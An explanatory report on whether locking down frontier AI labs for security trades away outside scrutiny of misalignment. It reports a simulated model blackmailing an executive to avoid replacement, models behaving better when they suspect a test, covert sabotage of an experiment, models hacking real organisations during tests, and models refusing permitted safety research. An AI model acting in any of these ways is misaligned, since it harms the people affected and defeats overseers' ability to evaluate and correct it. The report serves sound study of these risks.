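# Whether Locking Down Frontier AI Labs Trades Scrutiny of Misalignment for a Lead in the AI Race

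## What locking down a lab means and what the dispute is about

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Lockdown is the usual word for strict limits, for security reasons, on who may see a lab's models, methods and results. Some writers and officials in the United States want frontier labs to guard their work as defence contractors guard submarine plans, so that China and other rival states cannot steal it. Critics answer that these limits also keep out the academics, independent evaluators, legislators and reporters who might notice that a model had gone wrong.

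### What there is to steal

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who copies the file needs only some software and suitable computers to run the model. A thief also avoids the lab's filters and monitoring, which stay on the lab's servers.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued at length for lockdown in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, identifies algorithmic secrets as a second asset to protect, alongside the weights. These are unpublished methods that let a lab train a better model with the same computing power. They are hard to guard because many can be passed on without copying a file. Aschenbrenner compares them to the trading strategies of quantitative investment firms, which an employee could give away in an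 hour's conversation. They may also stay valuable for longer than a stolen model, which goes out of date, because the thief can use them to improve every model it trains afterwards.

### Faults that a model hides

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or breaks constraints in ways its developers did not intend. Much of it is easy to spot. For example, if a model falsely claims to have fixed a program, the user will find out by running it. Scheming is misalignment that the model hides from its developers. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which describes joint work with the evaluation group Apollo Research, compares it to a stock trader breaking the law to earn more and covering their tracks. To outsiders, a trader who does this well looks honest and unusually good at the job.

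In a 2025 simulation, a model behaved better when it treated the situation as a test. For Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers put the company's model Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that day and was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options for the model. In one version, they also told it that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and asked it to work out which before acting. Over 500 runs, the model classified the scenario as a test in its written reasoning 64.8% of the time, and it blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of those runs. It classified the scenario as real 21.4% of the time and did not commit to either answer in the remaining runs. When it classified the scenario as real, it blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time, so an examiner who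 saw only the runs it classified as tests would have wrongly concluded that it rarely resorted to blackmail.

Anthropic cautioned that it knew of no such case outside simulations, and that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what actually drives its behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the blackmail tests, but its own simulations found different problems in newer models. In a fictional AI lab, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly interfered with it in 11 of 20 runs, while presenting the work as legitimate. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered covertly.

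Models also still respond to signs that they are being tested. In November 2026 the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illicit shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls the result tentative. In Anthropic's own audit of the related model Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that awareness of being tested had affected a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company published little about whether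 this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Models do not always behave better in safety tests than in real work. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The evidence does not support a general rule about how testing changes behaviour, but it does support the weaker claim that good results in a lab's tests do not settle how a model will act elsewhere, and that the size and direction of the gap vary from model to model. The weaker claim is enough for the present dispute.

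Who checks for scheming matters because it is hard to tell whether the problem has been fixed. Engineers normally adjust a system until a fault stops appearing, but OpenAI points out that a model that no longer appears to scheme may have stopped or may have learned to hide it better. Special training by OpenAI cut covert actions in its o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%, but it also made the model more aware of being tested, which could account for part of the improvement.

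Adding checkers can make a hidden fault much less likely to go unnoticed. Suppose that each checker has a 5% chance of finding a given fault, a figure invented for illustration, and that their chances are independent. The probability that *n* checkers all miss it is 0.95 to the power *n*, or about 60% for ten people and 0.6% for a hundred. This result depends heavily on independence. A hundred people who run the same tests from the same assumptions are little more likely to find the fault than one person, and employees of a single lab tend to share tools, training and an interest in releasing the model on time. Adding checkers also doesn't help if none of them has the access needed to find the fault. If the only way to detect it is to examine the inside of the model, even ten thousand outsiders who can only chat with the model will not find it.

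### Three degrees of lockdown

Much of the argument is about applying the government's system for keeping secrets to AI labs. In the United States, officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret according to how much its disclosure could harm national security. A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see material up to a certain level. The person must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their job requires the information, so two colleagues with identical clearances may be unable to discuss their work with each other. People who leak classified information can go to prison. A scientist working under these rules cannot publish a worrying result or ask an uncleared expert at a university to check it.

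In the mildest form of lockdown, a company tightens its own security by vetting staff, limiting how many people can reach the model weights, dividing its teams and monitoring its networks. It still decides which outside researchers to let in, if any.

In the second degree, the company still owns and trains the model, but the government decides who may see it. The United States moved in this direction in June 2026. An executive order early that month set up a "voluntary" process for the government to preview certain new models before anyone else outside the lab. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, notes that a classified threshold determines which models count, by criteria "that no one outside can see". Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos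 5 models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the company responded by disabling both models for everyone.

The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. By then OpenAI had agreed, under pressure from the administration, to release its GPT-5.6 models at first only to users the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Outsiders have had little chance to examine the rules. The government had not disclosed the text of the June order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) assessed it. In August the administration reportedly completed its framework for frontier models and declined to make it public, according to the Center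 for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

As written, the June order shut out a British safety evaluator as completely as a Chinese intelligence officer, and it would have stopped some of the lab's own staff from checking the models.

The third degree is a classified project under direct government control, which so far has only been proposed. Aschenbrenner's essays describe what it might involve: data centres with no connection to outside networks, researchers working in secure rooms, security clearances and constant monitoring for staff, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. The degrees differ most in who can make an exception for an outside checker, which is the company in the first and a government department in the second. In the third, the checker would have to obtain a clearance, show a need to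 know, and accept limits on telling others what they found.

### Four things a lab can withhold

A lab can withhold at least four different things, and they matter differently to a thief than to someone checking for misalignment. People on both sides of the dispute often speak of secrecy as a single quantity.

| What the lab withholds | Value to a thief or rival | Value to an outside checker |
|---|---|---|
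| Weights | Very high: the finished model, without the lab's safeguards | High, but the checker needs to use and examine the model, not to take a copy away |
| Training methods | Very high: better models from the same computing power | Moderate: they can help to explain where a fault came from |
| Capability levels (what the newest models can do, including unreleased ones) | Some: they show how far ahead the lab is, and what is possible | Essential: nobody can judge a danger without knowing that the capability exists |
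| Safety evidence (test results, records of incidents, the written argument that a model is safe enough for a stated use, known as a safety case) | Usually low | Essential |

The risk of theft mostly concerns the first two rows, while scrutiny requires the last two and controlled use of the weights. In principle, a lab could therefore guard its weights and methods as closely as a weapons programme would and still publish what its models can do and why it thinks they are safe.

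The separation is imperfect. A detailed safety case may reveal something about training methods, and a rival may learn from news of a striking new capability which line of research to pursue. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), the evaluation group METR accepts that transparency sometimes reduces security and that keeping a model's existence quiet offers some protection. It recommends that labs disclose dangerous capabilities, and their plans for handling them, without sharing everything about their models. It says this should include models that no customer has used yet, because thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, and a misaligned model can do harm while the lab is using it for its own research, a practice known as internal deployment.

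The June 2026 directive doesn't fit the table well. It cut off customers who use a model over the internet, but they never receive its weights, so this did little to prevent theft. Officials said they were concerned about a possible way around the model's safeguards, which is a worry about misuse. Lockdown for that purpose restricts use of the model, which outside checkers need more than any other kind of access.

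### How the dispute took shape

In his 2024 essays, Aschenbrenner argued that the United States was about to lose its lead through careless security. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, opened the recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* with a call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, made the main reply in April 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* proposed letting scientists study the newest models while the weights stayed locked away. The government's limits on access followed in June 2026.

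Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both expect AI that surpasses people, perhaps within a few years, and both fear that it will be misaligned. They disagree about whether the greater danger is having too little time to work on the problem or too few people scrutinizing it.

At its strongest, the critique is that a misaligned model may hide its misalignment, and secrecy leaves the search for it to a few dozen insiders who have every reason to hope there is nothing to find. Critics add that this would happen just as the model becomes powerful enough for a single miss to be catastrophic.

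Supporters of lockdown reply that if rivals can steal a lab's work, the lab has no lead that would give it time for safety work. They argue that even the most careful developer would then have to race through the most dangerous stage, unable to act on anything outside checkers find.

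## What locking down protects

"Lock Down the Labs", an essay in Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, bases its case for lockdown on four claims: advanced AI will be militarily decisive, rival states will therefore try to steal it, the labs currently cannot stop them, and a stolen model or method would erase the American lead. There is good evidence that states will try and that the labs would struggle to stop them. The military claim is a forecast, and theft is only one of several ways to lose a lead.

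### Why a state would want a frontier model

Aschenbrenner worried about the theft of a later model that could do AI research by itself. He did not think the models of 2024 were worth much to a thief. A lab could use many copies of the later model to design a better one, which would then design a better one still. Researchers call this runaway process an intelligence explosion. If China stole the model just before the process began, it could start its own intelligence explosion, however far behind it had been. Aschenbrenner thought a few months' lead at that point might bring a decisive military advantage, so the United States and China would race and neither would have time for precautions.

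Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, but there is firmer evidence that current models matter for espionage. A US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model, in a joint test with American intelligence agencies, had found weaknesses in highly secure government computer systems within hours, though this did not mean it could have exploited them that quickly. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. A foreign intelligence service would want to steal such models and discoveries even if AI never decides a war.

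States do try to steal AI technology. Aschenbrenner cited the case of a Chinese national who was arrested shortly before the essays appeared and accused of taking AI code from Google. In June 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers affiliated with China had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year. China has historically denied such allegations. The public record probably understates the problem, because many national security experts told RAND (2024), an American research institute, that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. So the lack of any publicly confirmed state theft of a frontier lab's weights is weak evidence that none has happened.

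### What it would take to stop one

RAND's report on protecting model weights sets out the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that are usually used to rate AI labs. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a lab at that level could probably stop. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimates which attackers could manage each.

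| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
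| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable countries can each mount more than 100 SL4-level attacks a year.

To reach SL4, a lab must isolate the machines that store its weights, ban unauthorised devices near them, vet its investors and occasionally test its employees' integrity. It also needs four independent layers of security, because it must assume that a state already knows a way through some of them. SL5 requires eight layers, and the lab must keep its weights, except those in use for customers, on a network with no link to the outside world. It must also supervise everyone who enters and match the standard of protection for the government's most tightly controlled Top Secret material.

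SL4 also calls for a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Because the weights are a large file, the limit would make them slow to steal. If the file were two terabytes and the limit one megabyte a second, to use made-up figures, copying it out would take about 23 days, which gives the lab time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and barely noticeable to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

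The experts also disagreed about how many people should be able to reach the weights. Some insisted that the number had to fall to the low tens, while others called so deep a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND suggests resolving this with an interface that lets staff use a model but not copy it. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in a lab needs no direct access to the full weights, so SL5 rules would apply only to small groups. Outsiders could in principle use the same kind of interface.

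Outside connections are harder to reconcile with SL5, the top of the scale. RAND's researchers did not think anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and they wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version of a technical standard for it, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get there.

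Research would slow down too. At SL5, engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. The experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Their views of the whole scale ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to thinking that nothing would seriously hinder a top state. RAND's upper levels are therefore informed judgments that no lab has tested against the attackers they describe.

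### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

Limiting the data that leaves a building does not protect an idea that fits in a sentence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended the RAND scale to algorithmic secrets with the help of 20 experts and identified 44 routes by which a secret could leak. The experts worried most about people, including employees who let something slip in casual conversation or a conference talk. Even amateurs could exploit some routes, such as a careless former employee.

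Because researchers carry the secrets in their heads, the restrictions extend to their personal lives. At the fourth of the five levels for methods, a lab reviews what its researchers publish and post on social media, restricts their foreign travel, makes them report relationships and lets them work remotely only from approved places. It also bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. The fifth level ends remote work on the protected methods and adds on-site living quarters. It also splits the most sensitive work into compartments, whose members may not share what they know with other compartments or belong to more than one. This is awkward for AI research, which often requires combining results from several areas.

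Publication review affects outside scrutiny most directly, because a researcher with a worrying result would need the lab's approval to publish it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what protecting a method would take, including this review, but leave the lab to decide which methods deserve protection.

Recruitment would also suffer. A standard government background check can take months or years. By some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, so a project that required clearances might have to turn many of them away. Others would refuse the conditions. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would work for a startup instead.

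### What intruders have reached so far

Most known incidents were less serious than the theft Aschenbrenner feared, but several involved attackers much weaker than a state. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed that a handful of people in a private online forum got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day the company announced a limited release to selected firms. One of them apparently worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

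A later Anthropic safety report, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, appears to describe the same episode. According to that summary, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a digital key to Anthropic's models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, which was running without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. Nobody took weights, reached customer data or broke into the company's core networks. Because the intruders did not get a copy of the model, they could no longer use it once Anthropic cut them off.

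In one of two more cases that came to light in October, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

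On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested...*, 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, but a microphone in a meeting room would pick up plans and methods, which a thief can use without the weights.

The Financial Times reported on 4 December that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has looked into both labs' security, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached SL3. The report is about how exposed the labs are and does not describe a theft. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026,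 *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

Anthropic's own statements are better evidence than the anonymous ones, and they support the same conclusion. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic said its new protections for model weights were a defence against non-state attackers. In its August 2026 risk report, it called sophisticated insiders, and states with previously unknown hacking techniques, "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said no frontier developer was adequately protected against them.

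Aschenbrenner thought only the government could close the gap. A senior security expert had told him that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, it could probably succeed even against a lab that did all it could with private security. The expert said that cutting the odds below 10% would take something close to a government project. Unlike a company, a government can investigate staff in depth and imprison leakers.

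But governments lose secrets too. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful state hacks includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. On the same day as the Financial Times story, the New York Times reported that American officials suspected hackers with ties to China of using an AI tool to breach several agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not verify that report either. State control would probably make theft harder, but the argument for lockdown sometimes assumes a level of security that state control would not guarantee.

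### How much of a lead secrecy can hold

Aschenbrenner estimated that stolen methods could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. According to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a tenfold advantage is about 27 months of progress and a hundredfold advantage about 53 months. A stolen method is worth that much only if the rival would not have found it, or something as good, in the meantime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A thief also needs the chips, data and engineers to put a method to use.

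Even if nobody stole anything, rivals would still learn a good deal from products and published research. A product can show that something is possible and hint at how. Competitors could see that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better, and they set about building their own. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that openly available models were good in 2024 partly because labs had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier. He expected open models to fall further behind now that the labs had stopped.

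People carry methods from one employer to another. Aschenbrenner warned that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to anyone with the secrets in their head. Vetting and exit rules can make such moves harder, but strict lockdown may push researchers towards rivals by making the work unpleasant or excluding them because of where they were born.

Rivals can also use a technique called distillation, in which they ask a strong model large numbers of questions and train their own model to imitate its answers. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek used OpenAI's o1 model this way to build R1. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's strong results on a modest budget at least partly to distillation and the company's own innovations, neither of which requires a break-in. They add that the widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final run, and that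 analysts estimate the company spent well over $500 million on hardware.

A lab can limit how many questions each customer asks, but Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to put a model online and be sure nobody could extract sensitive information from it. To rule this out, a lab would have to stop selling access to its best models.

These other routes weaken Aschenbrenner's reply to the complaint that security slows research. He argued that keeping a lead at 90% of full speed is better than moving at full speed and having everything stolen. The choice is less clear if leaks erase only part of the lead. Suppose, with invented figures, that American labs make 12 months of progress a year and Chinese labs would make 6 on their own. Without leaks, the American lead grows by 6 months a year. If leaks of every kind cut that growth by 30%, the lead grows by 4.2 months a year.

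A lockdown that slows American labs by 10% leaves them with 10.8 months of progress in a year instead of 12, so their lead can grow by at most 4.8 months. Without a lockdown, the lead would grow by 4.2 months. To beat that, the lockdown has to cut leakage from 30% to below 12.5%, and it can do little about progress that reaches rivals through distillation or independent discovery. If nearly everything leaks, as Aschenbrenner believed in 2024, a lockdown that slows labs this little is worth it even if it works poorly. But the 10% is his own example figure, and travel bans and on-site housing could slow labs more.

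### Keeping a model in

Lockdown has some benefits unrelated to China, because many measures that stop thieves from taking model weights also make it harder for a misaligned model to escape or act on outside systems. Isolated networks, limits on outgoing data, detailed logs and a rule that several people must approve sensitive actions all serve both purposes. For this reason, Aschenbrenner called security the first line of defence against misaligned systems. Preventing theft also stops thieves from running a misaligned model without the original lab's monitoring.

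Several incidents in 2026 showed why labs need containment. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a configuration error in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked another company.

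Proper isolation would have prevented Anthropic's three cases. But in a fourth, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online.

OpenAI had a similar scare when a research model gained limited internet access, and it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. Its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Training offline also gives foreign hackers fewer ways in, so this precaution against OpenAI's own models provides some protection from theft as well.

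Locking down a lab gives only limited protection against a misaligned model. A model can do harm without escaping the lab's systems, for instance by sabotaging the lab's research, and a lab that uses a model to write its code has to give it access to important systems. Containment also doesn't reveal whether the model is misaligned.

The shared benefit comes almost entirely from restrictions on machines and networks. Restrictions on people, such as clearances, travel bans and publication reviews, may stop a spy but do little to contain a model, and they are the part of lockdown that shuts out outside researchers.

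## What outside researchers find and what access they need

The harm of excluding outside researchers depends on what they contribute. Outside scrutiny, in which people the lab does not employ examine a model or the lab's claims about it, involves four jobs.

Outside researchers can repeat a lab's own tests to see whether the results hold. They need the same test materials and the same version of the model, which labs often replace within months. They can also invent new tests, which is useful because a lab's staff tend to share assumptions about what could go wrong. To criticise the lab's safety case, they need the evidence behind the argument more than the model itself. They can also develop methods that the lab adopts, such as better ways to train or monitor a model.

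### From questioning a model to looking inside it

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into three levels, partly to clarify what the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI means by "appropriate" access. Although designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, the scale also suits tests for misalignment.

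| Level | Access to the model | Information from the lab | Time | What it makes testable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Asking questions and reading the answers and written reasoning; versions without safety training; filters switched on or off | Minimal: the model's standing instructions, topics covered in training, a list of safeguards | At least 20 working days | Obvious faults and a rough idea of what the model can do |
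| AL2 | Also further training on the evaluator's own data (fine-tuning), and the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Substantial: how the lab ran its own tests, and the settings customers get | At least 20 working days | Suppressed abilities, rare behaviour, the strength of the safeguards |
| AL3 | Also a full view of the model's internal activity, and the ability to change it | Comprehensive: full internal test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days | Hidden faults, deliberate underperformance, whether the lab's reported results hold up |

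Evaluators have usually had less access than this. They had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. For one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is much weaker evidence than seeing those results. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 was clearly feasible for frontier labs, but no outside evaluator had yet tried full internal access on a closed model.

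One argument for going beyond AL1 is that questioning a model can reveal a fault but can't prove there isn't one. If a model misbehaved in one conversation in 100,000 (an invented figure), an evaluator sampling conversations at random would need about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. At AL2, an evaluator who knows which reply to look for can calculate how likely it is from the model's word probabilities. Neither method works if the model recognises the tests and behaves well during them.

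*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes further problems with black-box access, where an evaluator sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. A model can have a backdoor, a fault that appears only in response to a particular trigger, and evaluators who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find it. A model's explanation of an answer often doesn't match how it reached the answer. A lab that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

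An evaluator who can see inside the model can calculate which changes to a question would push it towards a bad answer, instead of guessing. Changing the model's internal activity directly sometimes reveals a fault without anyone having to find the input that triggers it. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training almost entirely, so evaluators can use it to see what someone who stole the model could make it do. Casper and colleagues also want evaluators to see the lab's internal test results, so they can focus on what the lab has not checked.

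*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of plain questioning, arguing that it works the same way for any model, carries less risk of leaks, and produces results that are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. The paper treats questioning as the least an audit requires and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that looking inside a model also has a weakness, because the methods for interpreting its internal activity are still imperfect.

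Casper and colleagues also compared the techniques that each kind of access allows. They found that evaluators who can run any analysis through an interface, while the weights stay on the lab's servers, can use every technique available to someone who has the weights except copying them. Evaluators don't need to copy the weights, which is what a thief would most want to do. But the interface has to withhold results that would let a user reconstruct the weights, and in 2024 designing one that was both safe and flexible enough was still an open research problem.

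### What new tests have turned up

In a 2025 project, Apollo Research and OpenAI used a new method to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of rules against deception before acting. They then counted covert actions, meaning cases where a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. To find out whether the training carried over to unfamiliar situations, different researchers developed the tests and the training separately. The tests included 26 evaluations and more than 180 simulated settings. The rate of covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold in both models, from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

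The training reduced deception less in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. It could not fully explain the smaller drop, but suggested that the models' awareness of being tested might be part of the reason.

To see how much that awareness mattered, the researchers edited o3's written reasoning. Removing its remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Nobody could have run this experiment just by asking the model questions. Apollo also needed to read o3's raw reasoning, which OpenAI allowed in limited amounts during the project.

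A model may recognise a test without writing it down. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview, it found unstated awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for stated awareness. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have whatever tools the lab's internal evaluators used, unless the lab can show that the outside evaluators don't need them. Apollo does outside evaluations itself, so it has an interest in getting this access, but the o3 experiment is good evidence for its request.

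In February 2026 Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *A Science of Scheming*, which lists Apollo's evaluations, records the decision but gives no reason. The most likely reason is test awareness. Opus 4.6 was among the models that speculated in their reasoning about being tested, and Apollo argued that May that evaluators must assume such awareness affects the results of any black-box evaluation. Apollo does assess some models that show this awareness. The same month, it assessed Meta's Muse Spark and reported the highest rate of test awareness it had yet observed. Still, readers learn more from a refusal to assess a model than from a reassuring result that the evaluator doesn't believe.

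The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research, a narrower kind of misbehaviour (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 each worked as a research assistant in simulations of a frontier lab. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the model was working alone, and whether the research would change that model or a different one. Sonnet 4.5 also ran the simulations, playing the human user and inventing the results of the computer commands.

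An automated judge flagged a few possible cases of sabotage. The researchers read a sample of them and concluded that all were false alarms. However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, particularly with research that would reduce a model's autonomy. These refusals matter to a lab that plans to use its models for safety research. Outside the simulations, Sonnet 4.5 also once declined to help format the text of the institute's own test scenarios, saying that it didn't want to assist with research involving deception.

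Souly and colleagues list several reasons why finding no sabotage is weak evidence that there is none. A model might sabotage research only when it is confident of not being caught. The team tried a limited set of scenarios and looked at one route to harm. They also reconstructed how Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code sends its requests, and on ordinary tasks the models could barely tell the simulation from real use. On the sabotage tasks the models could tell the difference, often because the stakes were unusually high. Without written reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 12.7%. With written reasoning, the figures were 36.3% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but that is very weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test, because the institute could not read its reasoning.

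The institute's hacking tests did find misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The testers had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off. They learned something important about the model, but their test also caused the harm, and the institute no longer turns on internet access by default. Supporters of lockdown can fairly say that each outside tester adds another way for something to go wrong.

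### Reading the lab's argument

Labs have only recently begun to publish safety cases about misalignment along with outside reviews. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the company's models to be very low but not fully negligible, and Anthropic released METR's independent review at the same time. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports since then, and it tends to agree with the conclusion but find fault with the argument for it.

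In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. But it found some of the supporting claims weak, thought the model's awareness of being tested might have affected the results, and pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed. In May it was harsher about a section of another report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that AI automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR (2026) also published an updated review, which anticipated changes to Anthropic's public text.

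Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a good example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Others are that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if it had, the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic lists the ways the argument could fail, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

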